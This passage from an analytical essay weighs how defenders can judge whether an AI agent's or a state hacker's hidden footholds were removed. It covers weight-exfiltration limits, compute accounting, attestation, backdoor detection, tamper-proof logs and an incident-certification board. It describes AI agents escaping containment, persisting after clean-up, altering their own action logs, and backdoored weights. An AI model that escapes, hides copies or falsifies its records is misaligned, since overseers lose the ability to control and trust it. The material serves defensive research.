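Outsiders cannot judge how good the search was. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell writes that AT&T and Verizon both hired Mandiant to assess the incident and verify that it was contained. The companies declined to give her the documents she requested. She was still asking for a hearing in February 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2026). By then the US communications regulator had withdrawn the security rules it introduced after the intrusions.

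More intrusions have since been reported. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* describes a suspected breach of congressional staff accounts, discovered in December 2025. It also reports that the group spent almost a year in National Guard networks. These were different organisations, so the discoveries do not show that AT&T or Verizon missed anything.

In TelecomTV's *Telcos targeted by threat actor ‘sleeper cells’*, Rapid7 describes another China-linked group's implants in telecommunications systems, which do nothing until they receive a particular signal. Rapid7 sells security services and did not name the affected companies. If the firm is right, a carrier could watch its network for months and see no sign of such an implant.

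Old connections can also remain after an order to remove them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that a congressional investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States years after regulators acted against them. One carrier's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns* adds that the investigators did not accuse the carriers' employees of taking part. "Foothold" here means an open commercial presence, so investigators could find it in leases and routing records.

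Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government was warned four years earlier of security flaws that had put national telephone networks in a "perilous" situation.

### How governments lived with the doubt

Defenders in these cases never proved that nothing remained. The table shows how long the intruders went undetected and what defenders relied on afterwards.

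| Intrusion | Time before discovery | Basis for continuing to use the systems |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Up to 22 months | Forensic work, rebuilding and leaders' confidence |
| Barracuda | About 7 months | Replacement of compromised appliances |
| Volt Typhoon | At least 5 years in some networks | Each operator's own search |
| Salt Typhoon | Possibly 3 years or more | No detected activity and private assessments |

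The United States kept its telephone networks and power grid running while agencies and companies cut some connections for a few days and replaced the equipment they trusted least. The government punished the states it blamed but continued to talk to them. After SolarWinds it expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, as SecurityWeek reports. President Biden met Vladimir Putin two months later, and they agreed to begin talks on cybersecurity. In November 2024 Biden raised the attacks on infrastructure with Xi Jinping, and at the same meeting they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

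American leaders believed that a rival had prepared to sabotage their infrastructure, and they could not establish that they had removed the intruders. They still chose repairs, sanctions and negotiation, which is a strong counterexample to the idea that doubt about hidden footholds must push governments towards destruction.

Part of the explanation is how much the alternative, war, would destroy. In the earlier example from Powell's model, where fighting destroyed a fifth of the prize, a declining state would fight if its chance of winning was going to drop by 25 percentage points. If fighting destroyed half the prize, the drop would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than half of what they value, so no foothold would make war worthwhile.

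The same reasoning counts against a government shutting down a telephone network or regional grid in its own country, because the shutdown would certainly cause enormous harm. It counts much less against shutting down a single control network when crews can do its work by hand. For the power company, Barracuda is the better precedent, and it supports replacing the equipment that the agent probably altered and keeping the rest.

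The American experience also does not show that tolerating footholds is safe, because China has not fought a war with the United States since gaining this access. If it did, and used hidden footholds to cut power or water, the decision to keep running networks without proof that they were clean might look like a serious mistake.

### How an AI intruder differs

A human group's implant is of little use once the group loses contact with it, unless it has instructions to act alone. A hidden copy of an AI could operate without anyone directing it, if it had suitable processors. Human groups also have limited skilled staff, which may be one reason the SolarWinds intruders exploited fewer than 0.6% of the customers who could have received their code, although they also chose victims for their intelligence value. An AI that could run many copies might exploit a much larger share of its footholds,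 so the expected loss from each one left in place would be greater.

Partial removal is riskier when the intruder moves quickly. CISA gave the worst-affected agencies until July 2021 to finish their work, seven months after its first order. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by a new route within three days of the company's first clean-up in July 2026. CISA's advice to disconnect a network before removing implants matters even more when the intruder is an AI.

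The United States could also expel diplomats, impose sanctions and threaten retaliation against Russia and China, whose governments have a great deal to lose. An escaped AI has no territory, embassy or leadership that answers for every copy. A government could punish its developer, which might make developers more careful but would not deter a copy that did not care what happened to the company. There would be no obvious equivalent to the contacts between leaders that helped limit these disputes.

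An AI may be easier to deal with than a state in one respect. Russia and China can send more spies after defenders remove the first ones, but an AI with no surviving copies cannot return unless someone trains or releases it again. Complete removal would therefore be worth more against an AI than against a state, and could justify replacing more equipment than the victims of these intrusions did, provided the copies are on that equipment.

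## Forensic and monitoring capacity that would narrow the doubt

The victims of these intrusions had to work with whatever records and equipment they already had. Developers and operators preparing for an AI incident can decide in advance what they will need to know: whether the AI's weights left their systems, whether a copy is running, whether anyone has altered a machine or a model, and what the agent did. Each question needs its own tools, and several of those tools work only if they are installed before the incident.

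### Did the weights leave?

Model weights are unusually large compared with other data worth stealing. In February 2024 Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed exploiting this by capping the total data that can leave the servers holding a model. The cap would limit how much an intruder could take even if they controlled every one of those servers and nobody recognised the attack.

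The minimum time to send out a model is its size divided by the daily cap on outgoing data. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, a 1-terabyte model (1,000 GB) would take at least 100 days. Compression shortens that time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of ability. They expect that larger models might shrink much further, but have not shown that a model compressed that far would still work well.

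| Daily cap | No compression | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 63 days | 10 days |

The longer a theft must take, the more time defenders have to notice it. If they have a 2% chance of noticing it each day, they have an 87% chance of catching it within 100 days but only an 11% chance within six.

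These figures assume that the intruder can use the whole allowance, although most of it would normally carry answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect weights hidden in those answers. Given the same prompt and random seed, a model should produce almost the same text, so a separate, trusted server can recompute a sample of the answers and flag any that differ. In tests on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, the best result left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. For a 1-terabyte model sending out 1,000 GB a day, that would raise the minimum time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200. If the intruder could compress the weights 16-fold, the minimum would fall to about 13 days.

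Records of outbound data also help after an incident. Suppose an agent had access to the weights for five days, and a meter shows that 50 GB left in that time. The full model cannot have left, and neither can a copy compressed 16 times, which would take up 62.5 GB, but a copy compressed 100 times could have. Few other tools let investigators rule something out rather than merely fail to find it. The meter has to be separate from the machines under suspicion. Redwood Research suggests splitting the cable's signal between several monitors built from different hardware.

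A meter covers only the routes it is attached to, so it would miss a person carrying a disk out of the building. An intruder could also use the model where it is, or train an imitation on its answers, a risk that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses. Limits on data transfer do almost nothing to protect credentials, because a password is only a few characters long.

Developers have begun to use such limits. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" ones in *Activating ASL3 protections* and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights before being detected became very difficult. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It would require hardware to enforce the cap around isolated enclaves that hold the weights, and it aims to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. The power company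 rents its agent, so its managers would have to ask the developer what the developer's meters recorded.

### Is a copy running?

A running copy uses processors, memory and electricity. Compute accounting means matching that use against a list of approved jobs and investigating any use that nobody can explain. It works best inside a developer's own network, where a complete inventory should have revealed the saved model that OpenAI overlooked for six days.

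Records of processor use can miss a running copy of an AI model if the copy's share of processors is smaller than the margin of error. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 processors with 80 GB of memory each to hold its weights, which is 0.013% of a data centre with 100,000 such processors. If the records are accurate to within 1%, as many as 1,000 processors could be doing unexplained work, enough for 76 copies. The records would also miss a copy that is stored but not running, because it uses no processors.

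Outside the developer's network, defenders depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models. The rule would help against someone building a new model, but an escaped copy needs only enough computing power to run, and it might break into other people's machines instead of renting any.

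An agent that rents a model from a provider is even less conspicuous. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the output of a highly active agent would cost about $75 a day, and note that customers can buy access under a pseudonym. Automated checks would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, one of them a rogue agent, and its check wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent customers to have a chance of finding the agent.

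Investigators can also look for public traces of uncontrolled AI. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds and rate how practical and how informative each would be. Conversations that users publish after an AI has misbehaved are among the most practical. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming in a collection of more than 183,000 such transcripts. But most involved AI systems misbehaving while in use, and they do not show that any copy was running outside its developer's control.

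Unexpected connections, or signs of an AI replicating across infrastructure, would be more direct evidence. Bollinger and colleagues consider these hard to find unless regulators gain access to private data. The experts they interviewed had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on a model hosted in the cloud has to contact one of these providers, but a copy running on its own hardware does not.

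These methods are still exploratory, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that no copy exists. Their main advantage is that people can use them after an incident without anyone's permission, as outsiders did when they found the websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages.

### Is this machine unaltered?

An altered operating system can give false answers about itself. Attestation avoids relying on those answers by starting from hardware that software cannot easily change. It uses fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A typical system works as follows:

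1. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside a security chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, a small program built into the hardware takes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it.
3. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chip stores a running record of the fingerprints, which software can add to but cannot rewrite.
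4. A separate, trusted computer sends the machine a new random number.
5. The chip uses its key to sign the record together with that number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
6. The trusted computer checks the signature and compares the record with that of a known-good state.

A match in start-up attestation is strong evidence that the machine started with the approved software, but not that the software is harmless. The altered Orion updates would have passed. Attestation at start-up also does not detect stolen passwords, misuse of unaltered programs or later changes in memory.

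Many ordinary servers and laptops already contain suitable chips, but older industrial equipment often does not. The processors that run AI models also lack some protections. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on a protected part of the host computer to isolate their memory and check their code, and manufacturers do not claim that commercial designs withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI processor to have its own protected identity and to be able to shut out the host. Chip makers need years to add such features, so buyers have to ask for them early.

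If the power company had no attestation before the incident, it can still rebuild its machines from a known-good state. Engineers would copy each disk as evidence, wipe the machine, and install software saved offline before the agent arrived. They would then issue new credentials and inspect the old settings before restoring any. Rebuilding raises *e*, the share of the risk removed, without making the search more sensitive.

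The saved software has to be older than the first intrusion, but investigators may have dated that intrusion wrongly. They can reduce this risk by comparing the software's fingerprints with those of copies held by the vendor and another customer. Wiping a disk does not remove code built into other components, so engineers may have to replace equipment they cannot check. Replacements can also arrive altered. For critical parts, Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical tests. A company that buys and checks spares in advance does not have to do this work or wait for deliveries during an outage.

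### Are these weights unaltered?

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that they could hide harmful behaviour in a model by altering fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up its network (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The model behaved normally in standard safety tests but issued an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, such as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, which would require access to the model's stored weights.

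Advanced AI agents could spot unusual changes when the researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required a comparison with the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

If the developer recorded the fingerprint of the original model's weights and kept it somewhere safe, a matching fingerprint shows that a copy has the same weights. Further training changes the fingerprint even if nobody has tampered with the model, so investigators then have to study how the weights changed. Help Net Security explains that ordinary training tends to alter weights broadly, while hidden additions tend to involve large changes in a few places.

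How well this works against a determined opponent is unknown. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for AI auditors. He adds that catching experimental changes does not show that a scanner would catch an attack designed to evade it.

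Sometimes there is no trustworthy original to compare a model with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research towards a scanner for models that anyone can download. Microsoft also cites earlier work at Anthropic in which further safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour. When a trustworthy original does exist, restoring its weights is therefore safer than retraining the suspect model.

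Comparing stored files also doesn't establish which weights produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company began signing all model text in its internal traffic, and says this has already caught one rare, harmless error. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a test of the system.

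A power company would learn little about footholds from a perfect match between an agent's weights and a reference copy, because the agent can leave a password or an implant on the network without changing its weights.

### What did the agent do?

A complete record of what an agent touched is the best guide to where it may have left a foothold. In tests, AI agents have altered records of their own actions, so the record has to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

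A write-once log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an early entry must recompute all the later ones. If an independent party receives entries as they occur and keeps the latest fingerprint, a rewritten log will not match it. That party should share no administrator accounts with the company, because an agent that obtained a shared account could get into both systems.

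Such a log can show that nobody has altered an entry since the independent party received it, but not that the entry was true or complete. Investigators should therefore rely on records of the files the agent opened and the connections it made, not on its own description of its work. Bollinger and colleagues note that monitoring at the core of the operating system resists tampering even if an agent modifies its own logging. However, this monitoring does not record activity on other networks.

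The power company may have an unplanned second record of its agent's activity in the model provider's log, because the agent sent the provider a request for each step of its reasoning. If the provider's log has 940 requests and the company's has 900, investigators know that 40 are missing from the company's log and when they occurred. This works only if the provider kept the requests, and some providers let business customers turn that logging off.

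Write-once storage is an established technology, but AI developers have been slow to commit to it publicly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) quotes an OpenAI document that describes logging all agent actions in an uneditable database, and found no public plan from xAI or Zhipu AI for controlling AI agents. How long companies keep logs also matters, because 180 days of logs would have missed most of the 22 months that the SolarWinds intruders may have spent undetected.

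### Which tools narrow the doubt most

A tool's value depends on which footholds are likely and which ones investigators would miss without it. Suppose 100 of a thousand power companies have a foothold. At 60 the foothold is a working credential, at 30 it is altered software, and at 10 it is a copy of the agent's weights stored elsewhere. The figures below are invented, and each row adds a tool to those above it.

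| Tools available | Credentials found (of 60) | Altered software found (of 30) | Copies found (of 10) | Sensitivity | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30% | 7.2% |
| Independent logs | 54 | 15 | 0 | 69% | 3.3% |
| Attestation | 54 | 27 | 0 | 81% | 2.1% |
| Outbound meters at the developer | 54 | 27 | 8 | 89% | 1.2% |

Logs raise the search's sensitivity the most, enough to take it past 58%, the point at which investigating costs less than shutting down at once. Meters add only eight percentage points, but they reveal copies that the other tools miss, and copies could be the most dangerous kind of foothold. Without meters, 10 of the 19 footholds that investigators miss are copies.

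The next table ranks all the tools by how much they would probably help, given time to prepare. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured these tools against an AI trying to hide.

| Rank | Tool | Main benefit | Needed before the incident? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent logs | Lead investigators to credentials and implants | Yes | Established, but patchy for AI agents |
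| 2 | Outbound limits and meters | Slow or rule out the departure of weights | Yes | In early use |
| 3 | Rebuilding and replacement | Remove footholds nobody has found | Only clean copies and spares | Established |
| 4 | Attestation | Reveals altered software | Yes | Common in servers, incomplete in AI processors |
| 5 | Weight comparison | Reveals altered models | Only a trusted original | Simple for exact copies, otherwise experimental |
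| 6 | Compute accounting and customer checks | Find large running copies | Mostly | Partial |
| 7 | Search for public traces | Provides occasional leads | No | Exploratory |

For a company that has already had an incident and did not prepare, rebuilding moves to the top of the list.

Defenders can also limit the damage a missed foothold could do. If tighter limits cut the loss from 1,000 to 300, the 5% threshold for a shutdown rises to about 17%, and even the ordinary search in the example would justify reconnecting. Microsoft's advice, as listed by Help Net Security, is to give agents only the permissions they need, isolate the code they produce, restrict outbound traffic, and require human approval for high-impact actions. OpenAI tightened several similar controls in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The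 power company could install a physically one-way data link, so that substations could send readings out but nobody could send commands in. Its crews would still have to operate the breakers by hand.

Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each miss 30% of footholds will together miss 9% if their failures are unrelated. But if a fifth of footholds are in places that no method covers, the combined sensitivity cannot exceed 80%. Two scanners that rely on the same operating system share a weakness, as do two AI reviewers built on the same model. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to links between facilities, where they require two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers.

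### What the monitoring costs

Complete logs of an agent's work also contain employees' messages and customers' data. The risk of misuse grows as more people can search the logs, and personal information is harder to delete if nobody can edit them. Companies could encrypt the entries so that reading them requires two keys, one held by the company and one by an independent party. Identity checks on cloud customers would similarly expose many legitimate users' personal information to find very few rogue agents.

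Developers do not want outsiders to learn how their models work, and governments may not want to reveal how they detect intruders. If investigators publish their methods in detail, an AI could read them and hide where they are weakest. But people cannot judge a clean result without knowing how good the search was.

Limits on outbound data can also interfere with ordinary work. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) warns that strict limits could harm users who need a model's answers. It suggests having the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write out the full text. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

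Anthropic's experience suggests some of these burdens may be manageable. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### Who could certify the result

A developer has the best access to its own systems and the strongest commercial reason to declare them clean. A security firm hired by the developer is more independent, but the developer can limit what it examines and withhold its report, as AT&T and Verizon withheld theirs. A government agency can demand access and protect secrets, but its findings may not persuade people who think the government wants to restore power or suspect it of exaggerating the threat to justify a shutdown.

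Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international monitoring body, independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry. Government AI safety institutes would help it obtain data that companies do not publish. It could spot warning signs, but it would also need legal authority to enter buildings, copy disks and question staff in order to certify a particular network.

Air accident investigation offers a model for combining access with independence. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets aircraft makers and airlines contribute technical knowledge to its investigations, but reaches its own conclusions. It also does not regulate the industry, so it can criticise the regulator. A similar board for AI incidents could include specialists with security clearance and others chosen by universities and public-interest groups. A levy on all large developers could fund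 it, so that it would not depend on being hired by the companies it investigates.

The board would first have to show that its search works. Before each investigation, a separate team could plant harmless test footholds without telling the searchers where they were. If the searchers found all 29 test footholds, the board could say with 95% confidence that they would find at least 90% of footholds like those. Finding six out of six would be enough to show a detection rate above 58%. These figures would not cover hiding places the testers had not thought of, so critics of the board should be able to choose some of the tests.

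In a credible certificate, the board would list the places it searched and those it could not reach, and report how many planted footholds it found. It would give the range of residual probabilities its members considered reasonable instead of declaring the network clean. Members who disagreed could publish their reasons.

The board could give sensitive details to the government and publish only a fingerprint of the full report. When it later released the report, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody, including the government, had changed it in the meantime. Until then, the public would have to accept some secrecy.
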